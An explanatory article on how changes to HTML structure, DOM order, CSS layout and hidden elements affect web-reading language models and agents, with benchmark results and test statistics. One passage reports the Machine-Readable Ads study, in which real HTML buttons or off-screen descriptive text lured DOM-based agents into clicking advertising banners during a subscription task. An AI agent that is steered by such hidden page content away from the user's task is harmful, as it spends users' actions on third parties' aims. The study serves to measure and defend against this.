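# How changes in HTML and page layout affect language models that read and use web pages

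## What does a language model receive when it reads a web page?

A web-aware language model is a language model, with or without vision, that takes web pages as input to answer questions, extract data or act. A web agent is a system in which such a model observes a page, chooses an action such as a click, and repeats this until the task ends. A structural perturbation is a change to a page's markup, the order of its items or its layout on the screen, without changing its content or functions. People mostly ignore such changes, but a model may answer differently or click something else.

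*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes a small test in which a page changed after the model had received it. Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model running on a single GPU, was shown a form and asked to click Continue. Two seconds after the page appeared, while the model was still computing its answer, a notice banner loaded above the button and pushed it down. The click went to the button's old position, and all 100 trials failed. In another 100 trials, the program around the model substituted the button's new position just before clicking, without calling the model again, and all of them succeeded. The model had therefore chosen the right button but used an outdated position for it.

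Whether a choice has a position, a number or a name attached depends on what the model receives.

### One page in four forms

Take a shop page with three lamps, each with a price and an "Add to cart" button. The server sends it as HTML, the web's markup language, in which tags enclose the text:

```html
<ul class="products">
  <li class="card">
    <h3>Desk lamp</h3>
    <span class="price">$30</span>
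    <button>Add to cart</button>
  </li>
  <li class="card">
    <h3>Floor lamp</h3>
    <span class="price">$55</span>
    <button>Add to cart</button>
  </li>
  <!-- and a third card: Clip lamp, $18 -->
</ul>
```

The browser turns this text into a tree, the Document Object Model or DOM. Each element becomes a node, and whatever stands between its opening and closing tags hangs beneath it:

```
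ul.products
├─ li.card
│  ├─ h3          "Desk lamp"
│  ├─ span.price  "$30"
│  └─ button      "Add to cart"
├─ li.card
│  ├─ h3          "Floor lamp"
│  ├─ span.price  "$55"
│  └─ button      "Add to cart"
└─ li.card        (Clip lamp, $18)
```

All three buttons have the same text, so in the markup only the nesting connects the second one to the floor lamp. According to *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide by Kulikowski and More on Google's web.dev site, agents assume that a "Buy Now" button inside a product's container belongs to that product.

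From the DOM the browser derives a smaller tree for screen readers, the accessibility tree. It leaves out most of what serves only styling and keeps each element's role, name and state. Programs that feed agents often print it with one line per node. The agent prompt in *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, gives each interactive element a number, a role and a text. In that style the lamps would come out roughly like this:

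```
[1] list
  [2] listitem
    [3] heading 'Desk lamp'
    [4] text '$30'
    [5] button 'Add to cart'
  [6] listitem
    [7] heading 'Floor lamp'
    [8] text '$55'
    [9] button 'Add to cart'
  [10] listitem
    [11] heading 'Clip lamp'
    [12] text '$18'
    [13] button 'Add to cart'
```

To buy the floor lamp, the model answers `click("9")`.

The fourth form is a screenshot. On the lamp page, it shows three cards side by side, each with a name, a price and a button underneath, and the model has to recognise the buttons by their appearance. Many systems make this easier with a method called set-of-marks, which *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) explains. A program uses the DOM to compute the rectangle that each clickable element occupies, then draws and numbers those rectangles on the screenshot. Here the three buttons would be numbered 1, 2 and 3. If the model answers "click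 2", the program looks up which DOM node it drew as number 2.

### From the server to the model

After the browser parses the HTML, scripts on the page add, remove and rewrite nodes, so the DOM a few seconds after loading can differ a good deal from the file the server sent. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, show this on the Forbes home page, where an advertisement appears after the first rendering and covers part of the area a reader would click. A tool that downloads the HTML without running the scripts gets a different page from the one in the browser window.

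Next, the stylesheet (CSS) sets the size, position and visibility of each element. The order on the screen can then differ from the order in the markup. For example, a style rule can put the clip lamp first in the row while its node stays last in the tree. The distance between elements can also differ. *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models* (Gur, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a login form whose markup lists both labels before both input fields. On the screen, "Enter Email Address" appears directly above its field, but in the markup the password label comes between them. The HTML attribute `for` can explicitly tie a label to its field, if the page's author has included it.

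A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, so a program has to flatten the tree into a single sequence, a step called serialisation. The program usually works depth first, which means it prints a node, then its first child and everything below that child, before it turns to the second. The floor lamp's name, price and button therefore come out together, after the desk lamp's and before the clip lamp's. If the program listed all the names, then all the prices, then all the buttons, the words would be the same, but the model would have to match them up by counting.

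Most earlier systems for web tasks used special network designs that followed the HTML tree. In work first circulated in 2022, Gur and colleagues instead fine-tuned pretrained language models on raw HTML, given as a string, and found that the pretraining transferred "remarkably well". On MiniWoB, a collection of small test websites, their 3-billion-parameter T5 model completed 51.8% of tasks after training on 12,000 demonstrations. The same network without pretraining completed 11.1%. The best earlier model trained only on demonstrations used 2.4 million of them and completed fewer tasks than the pretrained T5 model.

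The largest of those models could take 1,920 tokens, and a real page can have thousands of elements, so Gur and colleagues cut out snippets for two of their three tasks. They started from the element of interest, moved up through its ancestors until the subtree grew too wide or too deep, and kept that subtree. Current models accept far longer inputs, but nearly every system still filters the page, because long inputs take time and money to process and most of the markup on a modern page is of no use to the model. Vardanyan shows a single form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but two lines of accessibility-tree text.

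Filtering determines what the model can know about the page. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, point out that a serialised page may include a button far below the visible part of the window, which an agent working from screenshots can find only by scrolling. A serialised page can also lack information that a screenshot shows. Developers often use styling and scripts to turn a `<div>`, a generic container, into a working button. It looks like any other button on the screen, but Kulikowski and More note that the DOM may give an agent no sign of what it does. Vardanyan, who ran a commercial browser agent for a year, lists further gaps in accessibility trees: unlabelled buttons, help texts at the end of the document with no link to the field they explain, and stacked dialogs with no indication of which is on top.

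Screenshots also have limitations. On a date picker with cells 24 pixels wide, Vardanyan found that vision models often missed the intended day, and that numbered boxes overlapped so much that the screenshot became unreadable. Applications such as Google Sheets and Figma draw much of their content on a canvas, a single element with no separate nodes inside it, so a serialiser has little to print and set-of-marks has little to number.

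Products use different mixtures of page representations. Kang and colleagues classify OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents of Claude and Gemini as primarily screenshot-based, the open-source Browser Use as DOM-based, and the WebSurfer agent in Microsoft's AutoGen as based on the accessibility tree, alongside set-of-marks. A separate literature examines whether one form leads to more completed tasks than another.

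### Answers, records and actions

A model can use the lamp page in three ways. If someone asks which lamp is cheapest, the model answers in words that it is the clip lamp, at $18. For a price-comparison service, it may return a record for each lamp, with the name and price in fixed fields. If the user says "put the floor lamp in my cart", the model has to return something that a program can execute. All three uses depend on matching the right price or button to the right name. Of the three possible errors, only a wrong click changes the page, and the agent then continues from the changed page.

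Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, a benchmark that recreates websites in the styles of several eras, write the agent's cycle down formally. At step $t$ the website is in a state $s_t$, which the agent never gets directly. It gets an observation $o_t = O(s_t)$, in the form of HTML, an accessibility tree, a screenshot or a set-of-marks image. The model produces a response

$$y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_t = (o_1, \dots, o_t,\; y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

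where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability distribution over responses and $h_t$ is the history so far. A program reads the action out of $y_t$ and executes it, the website moves to $s_{t+1}$, and the cycle starts again. It stops when the agent has finished, gives up or can make no further progress.

The full history rarely fits in the model's context window. Ishmam and Marino use a common approach, which is to keep only the newest observation and the model's earlier responses. The only information the model then has about a previous page is what it included in those responses.

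The agent also relies on the page's structure to find out whether its action worked. The system in *WebFovea* (2026) takes a fingerprint of the DOM before and after every action (the address, title, number of nodes, text length, scroll position and focus) and tells the model if nothing has changed. The first version of the fingerprint covered only the main document, so it stayed the same when a click inside an embedded frame succeeded, and the model abandoned an action that had worked.

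### Grounding

Grounding means finding the page element that an instruction refers to. With a serialised tree, the model matches "the floor lamp's button" to line 9. With a bare screenshot, it has to produce coordinates, such as (450, 400). These often refer to a shrunken copy of the image, in which case the program must scale them back to screen pixels.

Identifying an element on a page and locating it are partly separate skills. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter models on screenshots of web pages. In one error, a model correctly described the "Notifications" entry in a sidebar, including its neighbours above and below, but gave coordinates somewhere else. In another, a model told to click the "First Name" text box clicked the words "First Name" above it. After the page was zoomed out to 70%, models sometimes clicked whatever now occupied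 the target's old position.

Similar misses can occur with text input. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a model that had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car-sales site CarMax. The model tried to type into a search box, but the selector it gave (a rule that locates an element by its place or attributes in the markup) matched no valid element on the page. Clicking the "Shop" link would have been a correct first step. The model may have expected a search box because most sites that sell things have one, but this is a guess.

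The better models now seldom click the wrong element when the instruction is plain. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) report scores of 93 to 96% for the leading open models on ScreenSpot-v2, a standard test of pointing at elements in screenshots. They also argue that some of the remaining errors should count as correct. The test accepts a click only inside one annotated rectangle, but the picture and the title on a product card often open the same page. They executed the clicks of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a demonstration shop, and about a third of the clicks that the rectangle rule had rejected carried out the instruction.

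Once the model has chosen, something has to connect the choice to the live page. Jiang and colleagues write $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ for the element that action $a$ refers to when the page is in state $s$. With $s_c$ for the page when the agent captured it and $s_u$ for the page when the action arrives, the action goes astray if

$$s_c \neq s_u \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

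In Chen and Wang's form, the action was a click at a fixed point, which belonged to the Continue button in the first state and to the banner in the second. The same thing would happen on the lamp page if a late advertisement pushed the floor lamp along the row. Jiang and colleagues tested a case close to this on ten open-source agents in early 2026. Agents that clicked by coordinates failed on such layout changes. Agents that acted on a DOM element often succeeded, because the element kept its identity when it moved. If the element had vanished, the action usually failed instead of hitting something else. One of the ten, Midscene, received structured page data but clicked by coordinates, and it failed with the coordinate group. For this kind of change, how an agent acted mattered more than how it read the page.

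Element numbers are safer than coordinates here, but they are valid only for the observation that produced them. If a cookie notice adds one node to the top of the tree and a program then renumbers the lamp page, the floor lamp's button changes from number 9 to number 10, and number 9 becomes the lamp's price.

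## Why is a change of structure a different problem from a change of wording?

After the cookie notice shifts the element numbers on the lamp page, `click("9")` selects the wrong element, even though the lamps and the user's instruction haven't changed. If the instruction is only misspelt or reworded, `click("9")` is still correct. Robustness to wording is usually tested by checking whether the output stays the same, so on the renumbered lamp page this test would count the wrong answer as correct.

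### When two outputs count as the same

Let $p$ be a page and $T$ a structural perturbation of it. A serialiser or renderer $s$ turns the page into the observation $s(p)$, and the model $f$ turns the observation, together with the user's instruction, into an output. The model is robust to the edit if

$$f(s(T(p))) \equiv f(s(p)),$$

where $\equiv$ means "equivalent" and not "identical". Two answers in words are equivalent if they mean the same, and two records if they hold the same values in the same fields. Two actions are equivalent if they use the same functional element, whose number or coordinates may have moved.

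For actions, the condition needs one more symbol. Let $\tau(e)$ be the element on the edited page that corresponds to element $e$ on the original. With $\mathrm{Bind}$ again standing for the element that an action refers to, robustness requires

$$\mathrm{Bind}\big(f(s(T(p))),\, T(p)\big) = \tau\big(\mathrm{Bind}(f(s(p)),\, p)\big).$$

If the model picked the floor lamp's button on the original page, it has to pick the floor lamp's button on the edited one. Mathematicians call this equivariance, because the output changes with the input. Answers to questions should instead be invariant, meaning that they stay the same after the edit. For a button $e$ on the original page, $\tau(e)$ is its counterpart on the edited page. If the edit adds a second button that does the same thing, $\tau(e)$ is a set containing both buttons, and the model can pick either.

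A model can be robust in this sense and still be wrong. For example, a model that wrongly buys the desk lamp on every version of the page satisfies the equation. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), a study of changes in wording, avoids this by counting a flip only when the model solved the original problem and failed the reworded one.

A model can also give different answers to the same input. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) measured how often three closed models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options were reordered and when the same question was asked again. Reordering changed the answer about as often as repeating the question for two of the models, and somewhat more often for the third. One changed answer after a structural edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the change, and careful tests use many matched pairs of pages.

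The serialiser, $s$, is probably the most important part of the equation. A misspelt word in the instruction reaches the model unchanged, but a structural edit passes through the serialiser first. The serialiser may erase the edit, as an accessibility tree does with changes to class names, or make its effect much worse, for example by leaving out a button that no longer has a button tag. Robustness to structure therefore depends on both the model and the serialiser, so a team that changes the serialiser has to test again even if it keeps the model.

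### Six edits to the lamp page

All six edits below are ordinary in web development. They change different combinations of the HTML, the accessibility tree and the screenshot.

| Edit | HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename classes | New names in the tags and the stylesheet | No change | No change |
| Add wrapper elements | More tags, deeper nesting | Usually no change | Usually no change |
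| Replace `<button>` by a scripted `<div>` | Different tag, plus a script | The text stays, the role "button" disappears | No change if the styling is the same |
| Reorder the DOM | Cards in a new order | New order, new numbers | New order |
| Reorder only on screen, with CSS | One more style rule | No change by default | New order |
| Add hidden duplicates | More cards | Depends on how the page hides them | No change |

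Renaming the class `card` to `x7f` doesn't change how the page looks if the developer also renames it in the stylesheet, but it breaks a selector that looks for `.card`. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) presents a web agent that builds up reusable skills and tests it on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, with id, class and data attributes shuffled on every page load. The agent's success rate fell by 2.1 percentage points, and those of two rival agents fell by 3.6 to 4.4. Ids need more care than classes because a label's `for` attribute refers to its field by id, and renaming one without the other changes what the page does.

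A wrapper is an extra element around existing ones, such as a `<div>` around the contents of each card. It has no role of its own, so a program that prints the accessibility tree will normally leave it out. But the path to the floor lamp's button changes from `ul/li[2]/button` to `ul/li[2]/div/button`, so a stored path stops working. A wrapper around all three cards could also change the screenshot. Flexbox, the CSS layout mode that often puts such cards in a row, arranges only the direct children of a container, so the row might become a column.

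The scripted button looks like this:

```html
<div class="btn" onclick="addToCart('floor')">Add to cart</div>
```

Whether replacing a `<button>` with a `<div>` leaves the page's functions unchanged depends on who is using the page. A mouse user notices no difference, but a screen reader announces a real button as a "button" and only reads out the text of a `<div>`, according to web.dev's *Custom controls have ARIA roles*. On the lamp page, line 9 would change from `button 'Add to cart'` to `text 'Add to cart'`, and a program that lists only interactive elements might drop the line. Adding `role="button"` to the tag restores the role. *Techniques for WCAG 2.0*, from the web standards body W3C, classes a scripted control without a role as an accessibility failure, and its example of a scripted checkbox also doesn't work from the keyboard.

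A developer could reorder the DOM by moving the clip lamp's `<li>` to the front of the list. The floor lamp's button then changes from number 9 to number 13, and number 9 becomes the desk lamp's button. An agent that repeats its old answer buys the wrong lamp and gets no error.

A style rule can make the same move on the screen alone:

```css
.products { display: flex; }
.card:last-child { order: -1; }
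```

The CSS Working Group's standard specifies that the `order` property affects neither speech nor the default order in which the Tab key moves through a page. Web developers have good reasons to let the visual order differ from the spoken one. In an example from MDN's *Ordering flex items*, a news card shows its date above the headline, but a screen reader announces the headline first. A newer property, `reading-flow`, makes the speech and Tab order follow the visual order. Chrome's *CSS reading-flow examples* lists it as available from Chrome 137. `reading-flow` does not move any nodes, so a program that walks through the DOM would still print the old order.

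A tester can move a node in the DOM and then use CSS `order` to put it back in its old place on the screen. This changes the input to an agent that reads the page as text but leaves the screenshot the same.

Hidden duplicates are common too. Many sites include one menu for phones and another for desktop screens, and hide the one they don't need. W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* shows that the method of hiding affects whether an element stays in the tree. An element with `display:none` is missing from both the screen and the accessibility tree, while an element positioned far off the screen stays in the tree. `aria-hidden="true"` removes an element from the tree but does not, on its own, hide it on the screen. If the shop hides a second floor-lamp card off-screen, a sighted visitor counts three lamps but an agent that reads the tree counts four, so the edit has changed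 the content for the agent.

### Five routes from structure to output

A change of structure can affect the model's output by changing the order and length of the input, what the filter drops, the identity of elements, and their position on the screen.

Token order matters because a language model processes each token in the context of the tokens around it. The DOM reordering changes every lamp's neighbours and its distance from the instruction, even though the words in the product list stay the same.

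Wrappers and duplicates make the input longer if the serialiser prints them. Ishmam and Marino measured the average length of the accessibility-tree observation across their versions of the same websites. It ranged from 769 to 3,069 tokens on the shop and from 2,015 to 4,195 on the news site, but only from 21,837 to 24,663 on the encyclopedia. The shop also ranged from 4.4 to 34.7 interactive elements per page, so an agent may have to choose among about eight times as many elements to do the same shopping. The versions differ in design as well as markup, so these figures don't measure the effect of wrappers alone. A longer page can also exceed a program's length limit, and the program then cuts part of it off.

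The filter determines which structural edits reach the model. The one in *Agentic Compilation* (2026) deletes scripts, style blocks and vector graphics, then elements hidden with `display:none` or `visibility:hidden`. It also strips utility classes (short names that only set the styling, such as `mt-4` for a margin) and keeps class names that describe what an element is. These steps cut the number of tokens by up to 85%. With this filter, a duplicate card hidden by `display:none` has no effect on the model. Renaming the class `price` to `mt-4`, however, would probably remove a cue that "$55" is a price.

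Element identity is the link between the model's choice and a node in the page. A renamed class or an added wrapper can break this link if it relies on a stored selector, and reordering the elements can break it if it relies on their numbers. Some tools at least report the break. *Snapshots*, part of the documentation for the browser automation tool Playwright, describes references such as `e12` that expire when the page changes. If the model uses a reference that is missing from the current snapshot, the tool returns an error and suggests taking a new snapshot. This adds a step, but it is better than acting on the wrong element.

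Reordering the lamps with CSS can mislead agents that click by coordinates, just as the late banner did on Chen and Wang's form. But many systems combine coordinate clicks with actions on DOM elements. Playwright's *Vision Mode* recommends using the accessibility tree for most pages and falling back on screenshots and coordinate clicks for custom controls that have no accessibility role. On such a system, replacing the `<button>` with a `<div>` could expose the agent to layout changes that had not affected it before.

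### Defences against typos and paraphrases

Tests of wording usually hold structure fixed. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for making small edits that preserve meaning, lists twelve cases in which a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly before an edit and wrongly after it. The edits were slips a real user might make, such as a typo, a doubled space or a confusable word. They changed only the question and left the answer options identical, byte for byte. *Fragile Reasoning* renamed the people in 341 maths problems and rewrote the numbers in another 336, for example changing "$5" to "5 dollars".

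The natural defences against a change of wording are to correct the spelling before the model reads the input, to put the instruction in several wordings and take the majority answer, or to train the model on paraphrases. Suppose the shop has moved the clip lamp to the front of the DOM. Correcting the spelling doesn't help, because every string on the page is already correct. Five wordings of "put the floor lamp in my cart" all come with the same reordered page, so if the order misleads the model, all five answers can be wrong. Spelling correction and voting also can't shorten a page full of wrappers, restore a button that the filter has dropped, or repair an outdated selector or coordinate.

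Training on paraphrases teaches a model that different words can mean the same thing. On the lamp page the wording doesn't change, and the model has to learn that the same button can have a different number. Paraphrase training might even do harm if it rewards identical outputs, because repeating `click("9")` after the reordering would wrongly select the desk lamp.

Still, text and structure are not entirely separate. A button's label is both text that the model reads and the name under which the accessibility tree lists the button. Playwright scripts can find a button by this name, so changing "Add to cart" to "Add to basket" can break a script, just as renaming a class can. Markup can also split words. *StressWeb* (2026), a robustness benchmark, includes fragmented text as one form of "noise". If "Add to c" and "art" are in separate elements, a visitor still sees "Add to cart", but the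 model may get two pieces on two lines. The benchmark's noisy pages also contain decoy elements and changed attributes, which resemble both old code and deliberate measures against scrapers.

Changes to identifiers are harder to classify as structure or wording. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes a test in which a program renamed the commands available to an agent, first to synonyms and then to meaningless tokens such as z1 and z2, and translated them back without the agent seeing. Every command still did the same thing, so this is a structural edit by the definition above. But the meaningless names also remove words a model could use to work out what a command does. Similarly, renaming the class `price` to `x7f` is a structural edit that also removes a clue to meaning for a model that reads raw HTML.

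Order can be part of a page's content. If the lamps are listed by sales, moving the clip lamp to the front falsely presents it as the bestseller, and a model asked for the bestseller should change its answer. The order of the steps in a recipe matters too. HTML has separate tags for ordered and unordered lists, but many authors put ranked search results in an unordered list, so the tag doesn't reliably show whether order matters. Even without a stated ranking, a model has some reason to favour the first lamp, since shops often put popular products first. A fair test of reordering therefore requires checking that the order of the items carries no information the task depends on.

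### Does rewording change more answers than restructuring?

The largest direct comparison uses short text questions. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) gave ten models problems from two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH) and one benchmark whose questions require several documents (HotpotQA). The models either reasoned step by step or alternated between reasoning and actions. The study covered 60 combinations of model, benchmark and method, plus eight configurations that compared the programs used to write variants of the questions. These 68 configurations contain 1,530 original questions and about 11,150 variants.

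Five kinds of edit produced the variants. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the wording. The other three, which Zhang and Guo call presentation changes, put the sentences or clauses in a different order, turned the text into bullets or separate lines, or inserted an irrelevant sentence. For each edit $o$, the inconsistency rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer differs from its own answer to the original, right or wrong:

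$$\mathrm{IR}_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_{o,i} \neq a_i^{\text{orig}}\right].$$

The gap $\Delta$ is the average rate for the two wording edits minus the average for the three presentation edits. Since a paraphrase usually changes more characters than a new line break, Zhang and Guo also sorted the variants of each cell into ten bins by edit distance and took equal numbers of wording and presentation edits from each bin. After this matching, the wording edits changed answers 19.69 percentage points more often on average, and the gap was positive in 64 of the 68 cells.

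That figure depends heavily on the Qwen models. Without them, the average over the remaining 48 cells is 11.10 points, so the 20 Qwen cells averaged about 40. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model also wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and a 7-billion-parameter one checked whether they still asked the same question, while the presentation edits came from fixed rules. If the smaller model sometimes changed what a question asked and the checker missed it, the wording edits would look more harmful than they are. On Qwen2.5-14B, which Zhang and Guo had held out, the gap was only 1.08 points in the four cells where they expected it to appear.

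The judging is also a problem. When a model from another family re-judged 1,486 decisions, it agreed moderately with the original judge (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 cells. An earlier abstract of the same study, *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise*, reported that the result was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for clusters in the data. The direction of the result is plausible for questions like these, but 19.69 points is too uncertain to use as a general estimate.

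It is also doubtful that the result carries over to web pages. Of the five routes, these questions involve only sequence order and input length. They have no page elements that a filter could drop, no numbers that could refer to something else after an edit, and no positions on a screen. Rearranging the sentences of a maths problem doesn't change its correct answer. The model also receives the edited text only once, at the start, whereas a web agent gets a new observation after every action and may encounter the changed structure each time. HotpotQA is the closest of the three benchmarks to a list of products, because the reordering also applied to its supporting documents. $\Delta$ is a difference between two rates, so it could be 20 points whether presentation edits changed 5% of answers or 25%.

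Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking MLLM-based Web Understanding*, tested both kinds of change on actual web pages. Their benchmark, WebRRSBench, has 3,799 questions about 729 websites, and they ran it on 11 models that read screenshots. Three of its eight tasks measure robustness, by putting the same question to a model before and after an edit:

- For colour, they lowered the contrast of the page or recoloured some or all of the buttons, and asked for the most important button.
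- For text, they added spaces, exclamation marks or other symbols to a button's label, or swapped in similar characters such as "0" for "o", and asked what the button does.
- For layout, they deleted, inserted or moved DOM nodes while keeping the core functions and the position of the main button, and asked for the main purpose of the page.

They turn each result into a robustness score

$$R = \max(0,\; 100 - 3 \times \text{gap}),$$

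where the gap is the absolute difference, in points, between the task scores before and after the edit. A gap of 5 points gives an $R$ of 85, and anything above 33.3 gives zero. The table has the scores for text and layout, with $R$ worked out from the printed before and after values.

| Model | Text: before → after | Text: R | Layout: before → after | Layout: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.9 → 53.6 | 87.1 | 18.5 → 18.2 | 99.1 |
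| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.5 → 46.6 | 82.3 | 34.6 → 32.0 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0 → 53.5 | 86.5 | 28.7 → 27.5 | 96.4 |
| Pixtral-Large | 48.1 → 42.2 | 82.3 | 43.5 → 38.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1 → 70.8 | 72.1 | 47.4 → 42.5 | 85.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 65.1 → 56.1 | 73.0 | 49.6 → 42.1 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 67.6 → 59.7 | 76.3 | 37.3 → 30.5 | 79.6 |
| Intern-S1 | 73.0 → 64.0 | 73.0 | 47.3 → 40.9 | 80.8 |
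| Llama 4 Scout | 36.6 → 29.9 | 79.9 | 38.8 → 35.7 | 90.7 |
| Pixtral-12B | 29.4 → 25.2 | 87.4 | 32.4 → 31.6 | 97.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9 → 42.4 | 74.5 | 24.7 → 23.7 | 97.0 |

Every model did worse after both kinds of edit and lost more points on text (6.8 on average) than on layout (3.6). The two tests use different questions and measures, so these drops are not directly comparable, although the pattern resembles Zhang and Guo's result. In the text test, the edit changes the label that the question is about. In the layout test, a model can usually tell that a page is a lamp shop wherever the lamps are, so its summary of the page gives little idea of whether it would still click the right button.

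The two tests also use different measures, so five points on one scale need not mean the same as five points on the other. For the text test, Liu and colleagues used embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, to compare the models' output with a reference answer that four PhD students had agreed on. For the layout test they used TF-IDF, which compares the words that two texts share and gives more weight to rare ones, so a good summary in different words scores badly. That may be why GPT-5 has the lowest layout score of all 11 models even on the unedited pages, though it is unlikely to have understood them the least.

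$R$ can also mislead because it ignores a model's starting score. In both tests, the model with the lowest score on the original pages has the best $R$, and the model with the highest score has the worst. On text, Pixtral-12B lost 14% of its original score and Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 12%, yet Pixtral-12B's $R$ is 15 points better. The before and after scores are therefore more useful than the ranking by $R$.

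The colour test produced larger drops, and its measure, accuracy, is easier to interpret. GPT-5 found the main button on 72.6% of the original pages, on 54.9% after all the buttons had changed colour and on 47.3% of the low-contrast pages. The low-contrast procedure also removed some labels and marked a quarter of the buttons as icon-only, so part of the drop on those pages may come from missing text.

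A better comparison would keep the page, task and scoring the same and vary only the kind of edit. *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) came close to this on a copy of an Austrian news site. Nitu and colleagues asked agents to subscribe and counted clicks on the advertising banners at the side of the page. Three of the agents ran in Browser Use, a DOM-based framework, one each on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each banner was a linked image that included a picture of a button reading "Order Now". None of the three agents clicked a banner in ten runs each. Nitu and colleagues then changed the wording in the image to "Click here to order your subscription now", and again got no clicks. When they put a real HTML button over the image, GPT-4o and Claude each clicked a banner in seven of ten runs, and Gemini did in five.

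Here the change of markup mattered and the change of wording did not, the opposite of the pattern in the text questions. But the wording existed only as pixels, and these agents worked mainly from the DOM, so it was unlikely to affect them. The real button added a control and also put its label where the agents could read it. Off-screen text describing the banner as clickable worked even better, with nine or ten clicks in ten runs, while a description in a custom `data-llm-description` attribute got no clicks from any of the three agents. The filter may have dropped that attribute before the models could read it. The screenshot-based Operator used the "Subscribe" link at the top of the page in every run, whether the button was painted or real. That link was a correct way to subscribe for every agent, so these clicks measure which route an agent took, not whether it could do the task.

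## How is robustness to structural change measured?

To test whether an agent can still do its task after a page is edited, a tester runs the same task on the original page and the edited one. The instruction, model, serialiser, step limit, shop's stock and success criterion stay the same, so any difference between the two outcomes is due to either the edit or chance.

The testing software also has to stay the same between the baseline and the changed page. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested how agents running on GPT-4o cope with network errors, server errors and late scripts. The faults were injected with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the website and rewrites the traffic. Success did not fall when the agents ran through the proxy with no faults, so the proxy itself wasn't causing the failures. A structural test needs a similar control. If a tool parses the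 lamp page and writes it out again in a new order, the baseline should be a page that the same tool wrote out in the old order.

### Four measures and an invented example

Suppose a test has $n$ matched pairs. Let $b$ be the number of cases that get worse, from success to failure, and $c$ the number that get better. Then

$$\text{net accuracy drop} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}.$$

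Retention is the score on the altered pages divided by the score on the original ones. If a page has several versions, the spread is the best version's score minus the worst version's.

In an invented example, an agent attempts 200 tasks in the lamp shop and completes 150 on the original pages. The tester then tries two edits, A and B.

| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that get worse ($b$) | 24 | 36 |
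| Cases that get better ($c$) | 20 | 8 |
| Tasks completed after the edit | 146 (73%) | 122 (61%) |
| Flip rate | 22% | 22% |
| Net accuracy drop | 2 points | 14 points |
| Retention | 97% | 81% |
| McNemar's statistic | 0.2 | 16.6 |

The success rate ranges from 75% to 61% across the three versions, a spread of 14 points. After edit A, 24 of the 150 tasks that used to work fail, even though the net drop makes the edit look harmless. The flip rate reflects this instability but can't be used to distinguish edit A from edit B.

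McNemar's test looks only at the 44 cases that changed. It asks how surprising their split would be if each were equally likely to have changed for the worse or for the better, like 44 tosses of a fair coin. With the usual continuity correction, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

For edit A this is $3^2/44 \approx 0.2$, and for edit B it is $27^2/44 \approx 16.6$. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as A's about two times in three, and one at least as uneven as B's less than once in 10,000. When fewer than 25 cases change, Wang and colleagues use the exact coin-toss probabilities instead.

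A low value doesn't prove that an edit is harmless. The 95% interval for edit A's net drop runs roughly from a gain of 4.5 points to a loss of 8.5, so 200 cases are too few to rule out a loss that a shop would care about.

Net drop and retention can rank results differently. In tests by Kara and colleagues, network errors cut success on WebArena from 12.4% to 3.7%, while server errors cut success on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, from 42% to 30%. The WebVoyager agent lost more percentage points (12 against 8.7) but kept 71% of its success rate, against 30% for the WebArena agent. Net drop measures how many more tasks will fail, while retention is better for comparing agents of different strength. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) caps retention at 1. This cap removes chance gains but keeps chance losses, so average retention over many harmless edits would be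 below 1.

### Chance can look like sensitivity

If an agent completes a task with probability $p$, two runs on the same page disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 32% for $p = 0.8$. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that two runs of the same web agent can have nearly the same success rate and still disagree on a fair share of individual tasks. Suppose an agent passes half of its tasks in each of two runs on unedited pages, but 17% of the tasks change outcome between the runs. If the flip rate, the share of tasks that change outcome, is also 17% after a structural edit, the edit might have had no effect. The tester should therefore also run the agent twice on the original page and compare the flip rate between those runs with the flip rate after the edit.

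Chance flips distort net drop less, because they go in both directions about equally often. McNemar's test also allows for them if the pairs are independent. The pairs aren't independent if the server is slow during all the altered runs, or if the tester counts ten edits of one page as ten separate cases. Alternating between original and altered pages makes it less likely that a slow server affects only the altered runs.

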